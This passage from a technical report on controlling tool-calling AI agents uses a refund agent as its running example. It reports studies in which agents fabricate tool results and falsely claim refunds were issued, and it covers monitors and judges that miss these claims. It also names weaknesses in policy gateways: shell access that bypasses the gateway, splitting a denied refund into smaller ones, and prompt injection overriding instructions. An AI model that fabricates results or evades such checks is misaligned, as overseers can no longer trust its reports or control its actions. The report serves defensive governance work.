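| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3 | 74.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5 | 60.8 | 20.6 |
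| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.1 | 68.3 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | 52.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6 | 63.4 | 29.4 |

Text matching compared each answer with a stored reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". An answer passed if it contained one of the reference's first three longer words, so "Mumbai" was enough. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of these runs, but its answers usually named the right city or event, and it scored 63.4% on text matching.

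These accuracy figures apply to one harness and to models from 2025 or earlier. The harness told the models each tool's name and purpose but not its schema, so they often guessed argument names wrongly. When Gurram reran GPT-4o-mini with the schemas included, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Gurram also wrote the validator's rules while looking at some of the same data, so the rules could fit that data too closely. Changing 20 of the rules one at a time never moved average accuracy by more than 2.7 points, so any such effect is probably small.

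### What one wrong argument does

Gurram used the same simulator for an experiment on errors like A-1074, comparing pairs of runs in which the same model did the same task. In one run of each pair, software changed a single argument of the first tool call after the model had written it and before the tool ran. For example, it changed London to Manchester or moved a date by 180 days. Every new value fitted the schema. The agent could discover the change only by noticing that the result was wrong.

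Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the share of wrong runs rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Many agents had made no working call, so there was often nothing to corrupt. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. These pairs were selected by what happened after the change, so the second increase is weaker evidence of causation than the first.

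| Scoring method | Increase in errors, all pairs | Increase where the calls ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | +22.0 points | +44.7 points |
| Panel of three model judges | +2.5 points | +9.6 points |
| Text matching | −3.2 points | −9.6 points |

Agents rarely recovered. Of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, 157 failed because the agent never repeated the call with the right value. The judge panel missed most of the effect because it marked about two thirds of answers wrong whether or not the argument had changed. The panel could compare answers only with the task descriptions, so its result is weak evidence about judges that can read the tool results.

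Two models showed almost no effect because they rarely made a working call, not because they were robust. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and GPT-4o-mini mostly sent calls that failed validation. An organisation that tests its agent by injecting errors should therefore first check how often the agent makes a working call.

The current version of the paper withdraws several claims from the first two versions, including the claim that an injected error had about a 0.62 probability of propagating. The old method defined part of that measure by whether text matching marked the answer wrong, so some of the result followed from the definition. The current version replaces that figure with the validator's estimates.

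### Checking arguments against the conversation

A wrong argument causes harm when the tool runs, so the best time to catch it is just before. A second model can check whether each argument matches the conversation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven such judges in *Judges Follow the Reference* and found that they often reject correct values whose source they cannot see.

A judge may be unable to see the source of a correct argument. Harnesses often shorten old tool results to save space, so the order number may come from a part of the `lookup_order` result that the judge never receives. A currency of USD may be a schema default that the customer never mentioned. Ma and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct arguments overall. On two benchmarks with shortened histories, judges accepted correct values without a visible source 23 to 36 percentage points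 less often than values they could see in the conversation. On a third benchmark, the judge's input was complete, but judges still accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than visible values.

In a controlled test, judges scored values reliably only when the correct one was visible to them. Ma and colleagues took 257 cases and moved the correct value into a tool result with eight entries, placing it either near the top, where the judge would see it, or past the point where the input was cut off. They measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a correct value above an incorrect one; guessing gives 0.5. Four judges scored between 0.92 and nearly 1 with the correct entry in view, and between 0.40 and 0.49 with it cut off. When the cut-off value was compared only with wrong values still in view, the scores fell to between 0.27 and 0.40, so the judges usually rated the visible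 wrong value higher. If A-1047 were the last of eight orders, a judge with a shortened record might well approve A-1074 and reject A-1047.

Giving the judge the full history solved this problem but did not help with values that were not in it, such as ones the agent had inferred. A better method was to have a separate model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write down what each argument should be. Given that note, all four judges scored above 0.98 on the test with the hidden source.

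The separate model must not see the proposed value. When Ma and colleagues searched the history for that value and gave the surrounding text to four judges, three of them each accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong arguments. A search for "A-1074" will succeed if the customer has ever mentioned that order, and the match looks like support even if it is the wrong order. The largest judge, with 27 billion parameters, accepted only 2 of the 59. Larger models may be less prone to this error, though this judge still had the gap on all three benchmarks.

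### Results with no call behind them

In the "refund issued" case, an agent reports the result of a tool it never ran. Gurram counted such fabricated tool use in runs with an altered argument. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. These are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

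The harness caused much of this fabrication. In 462 of the 469 runs by proprietary models that made no tool call, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text. The harness prioritized the final answer and ended the run without executing the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness, and in 93.5% when it could use a dedicated format for tool calls. A harness can also stop the model after each request, or reject a final answer that follows a request it hasn't executed. These ordinary code changes should remove much of this kind of fabrication.

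The simulated tools probably did not cause the fabrication. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, Gurram found fabrication in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

The shop can search its traces for replies that claim a refund in runs with no successful `issue_refund` call. The call may have succeeded even if its span is missing from the trace, so the shop should then check each case against the payment system's records or a signed receipt from the tool.

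### Tool failures that look like successes

Agents also fabricate after a call that did run. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool and then gave it a result it could not use. Their main analysis covers 688 questions, such as a request for a bank balance. When told to base its answer on the tool's result, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied dishonestly 14.1% of the time. It either presented a value that the result did not support, or withheld the value and invented a reason, such as a policy.

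The rate of dishonest replies depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure. None of the replies were dishonest when the tool returned `status: error`, but 45.3% were when it returned `status: ok` with the value replaced by "REDACTED" in brackets. That figure includes replies that gave the placeholder as the answer, which a customer would probably notice, so the rate of believable false values may be lower.

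A short added instruction cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. It listed what counts as a failure and required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before each answer. Telling the model only to verify the result, without a way to report failure, left the rate at 4.5% or more. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none covered what to do when a tool fails. Every tool result in their benchmark was unusable, so the experiment does not measure how often the instruction would cause a model to report failure after a good result. A model from the same family as the tested one graded the replies.

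Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used longer tasks with real files and databases and found a less clear-cut pattern. They injected faults into 2,100 runs by four agents. Runs ended in a confident wrong answer 5.5% of the time for DeepSeek-V4, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 18.7% and 25.9% for two older Llama models. Agents also fabricated after some openly reported failures, including in 15.3% of runs in which the operating system denied access to a file. Reporting failures openly helps, but it doesn't eliminate fabrication when an agent has several steps left to work around the problem.

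Truncated data caused very little dishonesty in Sethi and colleagues' study (3.5%) but the most fabrication of any fault in Kaynar and colleagues' (38.3%). The two studies tested different kinds of truncation. In the account-balance benchmark, the result stopped before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing. In the longer tasks, a query might return half of the rows in a sales table, with nothing to show that there were more. One agent added up the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An instruction never to fabricate made no difference in these cases, because the agent had no sign that anything was wrong.

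This is a good reason to declare a result schema for the refund tool. If the payment system returns an empty confirmation number with `status: ok`, a check at the tool's boundary can turn that into an explicit error before the model reads it. Sethi and colleagues propose this as future work and have not tested it. A list of orders could include a total count so that software can detect missing orders.

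### Monitoring for false answers

Gurram also tested a monitor that ran while the agent worked and stopped it from answering after a second failed call, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld an answer on a third of 600 tasks. The share of tasks answered wrongly, as judged by text matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

Withholding answers at random also reduces the number of wrong ones. At the same rate, it would have brought the share down to 37.1%, so the monitor's choices accounted for only about 4 of the 23 points. When the validator scored the answers, the monitor did no better than chance. It withheld 186 answers on tasks that the validator could score, and the agent without the monitor had been wrong on 100 of those tasks. Random selection would have included about 130 such tasks. Some of this gap is noise, since two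 identical runs of the same model disagree on about 15% of labels, but the test doesn't support using the monitor to pick out wrong answers.

The monitor failed because of how its rules work. List numbering and parts of dates triggered the number rule. A call with a wrong but schema-valid argument runs normally, so the rule about failed calls triggered about as often with such a call (3.2%) as without one (3.5%). The monitor also had nothing to compare when the agent made no call.

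Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a monitor that sends the agent back to try again. Code checks whether the main values in an answer appear in the tool results, and recalculates simple sums, averages and counts. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews the agent's steps once an error has appeared. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. A monitor that only withholds answers could not have increased the share of correct ones. An early version that only asked the model whether an answer was fabricated rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

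This monitor was also weakest on partial results, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. With the code checks alone, fabrication didn't fall at all. If an agent receives only half the rows and sums them, the sum is consistent with the trace, so comparing the answer with the trace cannot reveal the error.

After the run, the shop can compare what the agent claimed with what happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, did this for 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, an agent told an airline customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it. Such false claims occurred in 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, or about 6% of all runs. The share of failed runs with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended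 to argue in its reasoning text that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Five model judges were poor at spotting these claims, even with the full task specification. Their best AUROC was 0.64, and they tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple word-based classifier reached about 0.83. Staff who reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious would find 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the conversations flagged by the classifier would be false alarms, and it performed much worse on a type of business it had not been trained on. For refunds, checking claims directly against the payment system should work better than either method, and Advani recommends such checks where the stakes are high.

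A false claim that nobody catches can lead to further actions. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent declared a flight booking complete without checking the page, then created two real calendar events with the status "confirmed". The calendar calls worked, so their form was presumably correct, but they recorded a booking that nobody had verified.

### Errors in the checks themselves

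Checks on effect can also be wrong, as the contradictory answer keys in Gurram's benchmark show. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs from four widely used tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5%. The disagreement rate ranged from 9.8% for the best benchmark to 30.5% for the worst, LiveMCPBench, which relies on a model judge. Over 23 complete reruns of the same LiveMCPBench setup, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Both the agent and the judge varied between runs, so the spread isn't due to the judge alone.

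Checks written in ordinary code failed in other ways. One benchmark compared entire database records and rejected runs over differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the task. In another case, a customer cancelled some flights and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the test marked it wrong because the answer key required $1,628, which included the cancelled flights.

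A check can also pass an agent that did nothing. In one test, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without starting either return. The run passed because the database had not changed, as the test required. Similarly, a shop that tests its refund agent only for unwanted payments could pass an agent that never issues refunds.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a benchmark in which code first checks specific facts, such as whether a calendar event exists. A model then judges only matters like tone, and cannot overrule a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts agreed with those of experts in 401 of 420 cases, and in the other 19 it failed runs that the experts passed. The comparison favours the new design somewhat, because its creators also chose the tasks. For a tool that pays out money, though, wrongly failing a run does less harm than wrongly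 passing one. A similar test for the refund agent would require exactly one new refund of $120 against order A-1047 and no other new payments, and would ignore fields such as the time of the last update.

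## When is a tool call permitted? Policy checks outside the model

Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* states, "An AI agent can perform perfectly and still violate your organization's policies." For example, a customer whose $450 order never arrived asks for a refund, and the agent calls `issue_refund` with the right order, amount and currency. The call is valid in form and meaning, but it is not permitted because the shop lets the agent refund only amounts below $200. Conversely, a $120 refund on the wrong order is within the agent's authority but is still a mistake.

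Permission depends on who is asking, which tool they want to run and with what arguments, and sometimes on what happened earlier.

### Instructions and enforced rules

The shop could write "never refund $200 or more" in the model's instructions, and the model would probably comply most of the time. But the model receives that instruction as text, along with the customer's message and the tool results. Amazon Web Services (AWS) argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that language models do not reliably separate commands from data. A hostile message can therefore override the shop's instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. AWS recommends treating the model as untrusted and checking its tool calls before they run. AWS sells such a check, but its reasoning is sound because the model can only propose a refund, and other software has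 to carry it out.

The check could also go in the refund tool's own code. AWS accepts that this is more robust than an instruction, but objects that rules scattered across many tools are hard to audit. For a shop with one refund tool, a line of code in that tool may be enough, but a central policy service becomes more useful as the number of agents and tools grows.

Microsoft takes a similar position in *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*, a post of 18 November 2026. It divides governance into four layers: the principles an agent must follow, the knowledge it may use, the choice of model for each request, and the decisions and actions that must be auditable. For the first layer, Microsoft offers "guardrails", which can inspect the user's input, a proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Each control specifies a risk, where to look for it and what to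 do if it is found.

A guardrail that looks for attempts to manipulate the agent can misjudge a message, whereas software that compares 450 with 200 can't get the answer wrong. Microsoft suggests testing a guardrail with one prompt it should allow and one it should block, which confirms that the guardrail is on but doesn't measure its error rate. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), AWS has combined the two kinds of check since June 2026 by letting policies use guardrail results, so a rule may apply a fixed threshold to an estimated score.

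### The refund rule in AgentCore Policy

AgentCore Policy, which AWS released for general use in March 2026, checks tool calls at a gateway. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway intercepts each call and passes it to a policy engine, which checks the call against the organisation's rules and returns a decision. The gateway then forwards the call to the tool or refuses it.

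The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), a Cedar rule has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope and optional conditions. The scope covers the principal (who is acting), the action (here, the tool) and the resource (here, the gateway). Conditions can also use the context, which includes the call's arguments. This version of the shop's rule adapts one that Jinno (2025), in *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*, gives as an example:

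```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 200 &&
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent"
};
```

The first line inside the brackets requires a caller who has signed in with an access token. The conditions require an amount below 200 and the role `refund-agent`. If this is the shop's only rule, the engine decides as follows:

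| Caller's role | Amount | Does the rule match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund-agent` | $120 | Yes | Allow |
| `refund-agent` | $450 | No, the amount is too high | Deny |
| `refund-agent` | $200 | No, the amount must be below 200 | Deny |
| `order-lookup` | $120 | No, the role is wrong | Deny |

The engine denies the $450 refund by default because no rule permits it, even though no rule forbids it. The engine allows a call only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference. A single `forbid` with no conditions stops every tool call at the gateway, and AWS recommends it as an emergency shutdown.

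Errors are an exception to this caution. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that fails with an error during evaluation. If a `permit` rule fails, the call loses that permission, which is safe. But if a `forbid` rule fails, the prohibition disappears, and another rule may let the call through. This could happen if the shop had a rule forbidding refunds to customers with a fraud marker, and the rule tried to read the marker on an account that had none. The refund rule checks that a role exists before reading it for the same reason. When somebody writes a rule, Cedar's validator also checks that everything the rule refers to exists in the application's schema.

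Jinno tried the preview version in December 2025 with a $1,000 limit. The gateway allowed a $500 refund and refused one of $2,000. Both responses had the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success. The refusal appeared only in the response body, so a monitor that counts failed HTTP requests would have missed it.

### Checking inside the agent

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, put the check inside the agent's own software. They hook into LangChain, a popular agent framework, at three points: before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. A version for the shop could look like this:

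```
rule @inspect_large_refund
trigger
  issue_refund
check
  amount_at_least_200
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

`amount_at_least_200` is a short Python function that the shop's programmers would write. If it returns true, the agent pauses and asks a person whether to continue. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider its plan, whereas a Cedar decision can only be allow or deny.

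AgentSpec's checks can use the user's request and the steps so far, which a gateway may never receive. In principle, a rule could compare the refund with the customer's message. However, AgentSpec allows an action by default unless a rule triggers, which is the opposite of Cedar's default. If the shop adds a `send_voucher` tool and forgets to write a rule for it, AgentSpec lets every voucher through, whereas Cedar blocks them all.

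AgentSpec tested its rules on 750 instructions to write or run risky code, in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs (91%) that remained after excluding two categories in which the agent had not followed the risky instruction. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. In tests with a household robot, the rules reduced completion of hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories and completion of safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took milliseconds.

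The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results show that the language can express known risks, but not that the rules catch unforeseen ones. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code but only 71% of the robot hazards.

### Acting on the trace

A third design checks policies against the trace. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argue that tracing tools "observe but do not act", so an organisation learns of a violation only after the damage. Their system, GAAT, adds governance fields to OpenTelemetry spans, such as the data's sensitivity, its jurisdiction and which agents have handled it. Each span has a cryptographic signature. A rule engine checks the spans against 25 policies, and an enforcement component responds at one of five levels,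 which are 0 (allow), 1 (alert), 2 (flag), 3 (redirect) and 4 (quarantine).

Repeated violations raise the level:

level = min(4, base level + ⌊violations in the recent window ÷ *k*⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down. With *k* = 2, a violation that would normally cause an alert (level 1) leads to a redirect (level 3) if the agent has four violations in the window. Quarantine cancels the agent's access to tools and blocks its network traffic.

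In the main test, five agents processed orders containing EU customers' personal data. Pathak and Jain injected 250 violations over ten runs and counted how many each system prevented.

| System | Violations prevented |
|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry with a dashboard | 27.1% |
| Cedar | 76.8% |
| Separate checks on each agent (NeMo Guardrails) | 78.8% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% |
| GAAT | 98.3% |

The other systems had default or basic configurations and did not receive GAAT's data on how information had passed between agents, so the comparison reflects the value of that data more than the quality of the rule engines. In one case, an order agent sent a customer's data to a shipping agent, which forwarded it to an analytics agent in the United States. Each hand-off passed its own check, and only a record of the whole path showed that EU data had left the EU. A Cedar rule could probably have caught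 the transfer if the application had supplied the path as context.

The timing is a bigger problem for refunds. Pathak and Jain report a median of 127 milliseconds from the end of a span to enforcement, yet they count a violation as prevented only if the system blocked it before the operation finished. The two are hard to reconcile if the span covers the operation itself. In the trace of the $120 refund, the payment system responded at 4.85 seconds and the tool's span ended at 4.95 seconds, so enforcement would arrive at about 5.08 seconds, after the money had moved. It could stop only later refunds. Payments need a check before the call, and GAAT's approach seems better suited to cutting off an agent that keeps breaking rules.

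### Do deterministic checks make an agent compliant?

AWS describes its enforcement as "consistent" and "deterministic", meaning that the same request under the same rules always gets the same decision. This doesn't by itself make the agent compliant. Four other things have to be true:

- The rules express what the organisation intended.
- Every consequential call passes through the check.
- The identity and context that the engine receives are true.
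- Calls that are harmless singly are also harmless together.

#### Rules that miss the intention

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a refund example whose rule does not match its stated requirement. The requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule tests for `amount < 500`, so it denies a refund of exactly $500.

The shop's rule has a similar gap because it compares the amount with 200 and ignores the currency, although `issue_refund` also accepts euros. A refund of 190 euros passes even when the euro is above about $1.05, which makes the refund worth more than $200.

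AWS's reply is automated analysis. Software translates Cedar rules into logical formulas, and a solver can then prove things about every possible request instead of testing a few. AWS gives several examples of errors it detects:

- A rule requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", because somebody typed "and" instead of "or". It can never permit anything.
- A rule applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, so it permits every order.
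- One rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for the same group. The first has no effect.
- An edit adds a condition to an exception. It looks stricter, but because the exception now applies less often, the rule permits more orders than before.

This is useful because people often miss such errors. However, AWS goes too far when it says organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". The solver can prove which requests a rule permits, but not whether the rule matches what the organisation intended. It would not flag a mistaken `amount < 500`, or a limit of 2,000 that should have been 200. If somebody changes 200 to 2,000, the analysis can report that the new version is more permissive, but a reviewer has to notice that nobody asked for the change.

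Staff can test a new rule on real traffic before it takes effect. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the engine evaluates the rule on every request but does not enforce it. A counter shows how many decisions the rule would have changed. If a stricter refund rule would have blocked 300 refunds last week, staff can look at some of those refunds before enforcing the rule.

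#### Calls that avoid the gateway

AgentCore Policy checks only the calls that go through its gateway. Suppose the refund agent also has a tool for shell commands, and the payment company's access key is on the same machine. The agent could then send a refund request directly to the payment company, and the gateway would neither check nor log it. AgentSpec has a similar weakness because it covers only agents in which programmers have installed its hooks.

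The shop can close the other routes by keeping the payment key at the gateway and blocking all other network traffic from the agent to the payment system. But it has to check which callers its network rules can tell apart. AWS notes that the rules on its private network entrances can restrict callers with AWS identities but not users who sign in with OAuth tokens, as in the refund rule. For those users, the entrance has to accept everyone, and a later check has to verify the token.

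The shop can also compare the payment system's list of refunds with the gateway's log each day. A refund that appears only in the payment system's list did not go through the gateway.

#### False identity and context

The refund rule takes the role from the signed access token, which the model can't change, and the amount from the model's tool call. A false amount could cause a wrong payment, but it couldn't get around the limit, because the tool pays the same amount that the rule checks.

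Other arguments are less safe. AWS's example of how rules combine includes one that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and reads that date from the tool call's arguments. If the model supplies a recent date for an old order, the engine applies the rule correctly to the wrong date and the refund goes through. The rule should use the date from the order database instead.

The application, not the model or the client, should attach the identity used in the policy check. AWS advises developers to take the user's identity from the authenticated caller, since otherwise one signed-in user could impersonate another. The shop must also decide whose identity to attach. If the agent serves every customer through one service account, the principal is always the agent, and no rule can check that order A-1074 belongs to the customer in the conversation. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity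 propagation* describes an alternative in which each request's token also identifies the end user. The shop could then look up the order's owner in its own records, add that to the policy check, and require the owner and the end user to match.

A rule can also require evidence from earlier in the run. In an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a lookup tool returned within the past hour. A similar rule for refunds would block invented order numbers, but the agent could still choose the wrong order from several it had looked up.

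#### Two $150 refunds on one order

If the agent issues two $150 refunds on order A-1047, both pass because each is below $200, although the shop probably never meant to let the agent refund $300 on one order. Cedar alone cannot prevent this because it evaluates each request separately. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which describes translating agents' instructions into Cedar, reports the same limitation for tasks that depend on the order of actions.

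AWS addresses this with Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. The shop could forbid a refund if the refunds requested on the same order in the last 24 hours, including the current one, total $200 or more. A first refund request for $150 would pass, but the engine would deny a second one made within 24 hours because it would bring the total to $300.

The rule has to count the right events. AgentCore records a request event when it authorises a call and a response event when the tool succeeds. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports an example in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. But a rule that adds up requests also counts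 failed attempts. If the first $150 refund fails because the payment system is down, the rule would block the retry.

Dogwood's totals have other limits:

- They cover one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session, so such a limit is "not a security control against a determined caller".
- A rule can look back 24 hours at most, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. Refunds on Monday and Thursday never appear in the same total.
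- Adding or changing a history-based rule ends all open sessions, and new sessions start with an empty history. An update at noon therefore sets every running total back to zero.
- Cedar's automated analysis does not work on these conditions. The shop can express more of what it intends, but it loses the proofs that helped it find mistakes.

A stable session identifier for each customer solves part of the first problem if the shop's application sets it and the agent cannot change it. However, the refund tool is a better place to enforce a limit on the total refunded per order. It can read all earlier refunds on A-1047 from the database, regardless of session or day, and lock the order's record so that two simultaneous requests cannot both pass. Dogwood is more useful for sequences that no single tool can detect, such as reading confidential data and then sending an external message.

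### What to record about each decision

Denied calls are some of the most useful evidence in the gateway's record. Suppose the agent requests a $450 refund and the engine denies it. The agent then issues three refunds of $150 on the same order. A log of only permitted calls would show three ordinary refunds, and only the denial shows that the agent split a payment it was not allowed to make. Denials can also reveal an attack, or a rule so strict that it rejects customers with valid claims. Dogwood rules can use denials too, for example by blocking transfers for three minutes after a denied balance lookup.

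Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, examined the records of the preview version. With enforcement off, Kanno sent refunds of $500 and $2,000 under the $1,000 limit. Both went through, and apart from the amounts their ordinary log entries looked alike. The decision appeared only in the trace, which somebody has to switch on separately. Its span for the $2,000 refund answers some of an auditor's questions:

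| Question | Content of the span |
|---|---|
| What did the engine decide? | `DENY` |
| Did the gateway enforce the decision? | No, the mode was `LOG_ONLY` |
| Why did the engine deny the call? | "no determining policies" |
| Which rules decided it? | An empty list |
| Which version of the rules was in force? | The engine's identifier, but no version |
| What was the amount? | Absent; the gateway's log has it |

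An auditor who looked only at the decision would conclude that the gateway had stopped a refund that the tool issued. The record therefore has to include the mode, and a shared trace identifier has to link the decision to the refund amount.

The missing version matters because a rule can change while its name and identifier stay the same. For example, AWS's update command could raise the limit in `refund-limit` from $200 in March to $500 in April. According to AWS, changes take a few seconds to reach the engine, so the time of a call does not always show which version applied. When the engine makes a decision, it should record the rule's version number, or a hash of its text, in that decision. An auditor can then check whether somebody had approved that version.

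The stated reason is also too vague. "No determining policies" means only that no `permit` rule matched, so a refund that was too large and a caller without the right role produce the same message. The shop can fix this by adding a rule that forbids refunds of $200 or more. The $450 refund would still be denied, but the list of deciding rules should then include the refund limit, and staff could give the customer a specific reason. The rule also keeps the limit in force if somebody later writes a broader `permit`, which is AWS's argument for writing `forbid` rules in a system that denies by default.

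## Tying each action to an approved release

Policy rules are only one of the things that determine whether an agent pays a refund. The model, its instructions, the tool definitions and the harness matter too, and each can change on its own. A governed deployment pipeline is a fixed series of steps that every version of an agent must pass before it serves all customers, with records that link its later actions to the version somebody approved. For the refund agent, the steps could look like this:

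1. The shop registers the agent with its purpose, its tools and a named owner who answers for it.
2. The team fixes a release record, which lists the exact model, prompt, tools, schemas and policies it wants to use together.
3. The team tests this combination on recorded conversations and on invented ones, such as a customer asking for a refund on somebody else's order.
4. A person who did not write the change compares it with the current release, reads the test results, and approves or rejects it.
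5. The new release handles a small share of refund requests, say 2%, while the old one handles the rest. Engineers call this a canary release.
6. Staff watch refund totals, denied calls and complaints for both releases.
7. The owner widens the new release, or rolls back to the old one if the new one crosses a limit set in advance.
8. The team turns every incident into a test that later releases have to pass.

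Rolling back an agent to its previous release doesn't recover money the new release has already paid out. If the new release has paid 40 wrong refunds, staff still have to find them, which is easy only if each trace identifies the release.

Recorded conversations are realistic, but replaying them fails when the new version of the agent acts differently. If the new version looks up the customer's account before the order, the recording may contain no result for that call. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes testing at the digital bank Nubank that uses models to fill such gaps. One model plays a customer with a given name, city, problem and tone, and another makes up the result of each tool call. These results may be tidier than those of a real payment system, so a tool that moves money should also be tested in the payment company's own test environment.

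A new release can raise the average score and still break cases that used to pass. Suppose the old release passes 280 of 300 tests and the new one passes 284, because it fixes ten cases and breaks six. *AgentDevel* (2026) therefore looks at individual cases that flip from pass to fail when deciding whether to promote a release. *RADE* (2026) proposes a broader measure, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or handing over to staff. If they differ on 12 of 300 requests, the drift is 4%, and a reviewer can read those 12. The measure doesn't detect when a new version still pays a refund but pays the wrong amount, so *RADE* pairs it with a correctness check.

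Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report that a new version of Nubank's customer support agent reaches customers only if its offline scores match or beat the current version's, and then only in an experiment that compares the two. For card delivery, the agent raised a customer satisfaction score by 37 percentage points over earlier variants, and the share of requests resolved without staff by 29 points. These gains come from redesigning the whole agent, so they don't show how many faulty releases the tests stopped.

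In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers and found little research that follows a fault from diagnosis through a tested repair to later releases. One staged procedure in their survey resembles the steps above, but nobody has evaluated it. They also describe a four-month pilot of a testing tool, AgentEval, in which 8 alerts were genuine regressions, 12 were borderline and 3 were false alarms. A team that adopts such a pipeline can expect to spend time on alerts that turn out to be minor.

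### Which identifiers must appear in the trace

A release identifier in the trace is useful, but it only shows which release the harness reported running. The trace should also contain identifiers for the components in use, so that software can compare them with the release record.

| In the release record | In every trace |
|---|---|
| Release identifier, such as `refund-agent-12` | The same identifier, on the root span |
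| Exact model version and settings | The requested settings and the model name the provider returned, on each model call |
| Hash of the instructions | Hash of the instructions the harness sent |
| Hash of each tool's description and schema | Hash of each definition the harness sent, and of the tool it called |
| Version of each policy | The version the engine applied, on each decision |
| Harness build number | The build that ran, on the root span |
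| Owner, test results, approver and date | Nothing more; the release identifier leads to them |

The hash of the instructions should cover only the fixed text, because including the customer's message would make every hash different. These hashes are small and contain no customer data, so the shop can keep them even when content capture is off.

The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends recording at least the versions of the model, prompt, tool wrappers and policy. Common advice is weaker. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists seven fields for a standard log entry, including the agent, the session and the reason for a decision, but no release or version. An auditor with that log could tell which agent paid a refund, but not which version of the agent was running.

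A long run can also start on one release and end on another. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic kept old and new versions of its research agent running side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one, so that an update did not disrupt running agents. The refund agent should likewise finish each run on the release it started with. Otherwise, a single identifier on the root span would be wrong for part of the trace.

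### How an agent changes without new code

An agent can behave differently tomorrow even if the shop's programmers change nothing, whereas ordinary software mostly behaves the same until somebody installs a new version of it or of something it depends on.

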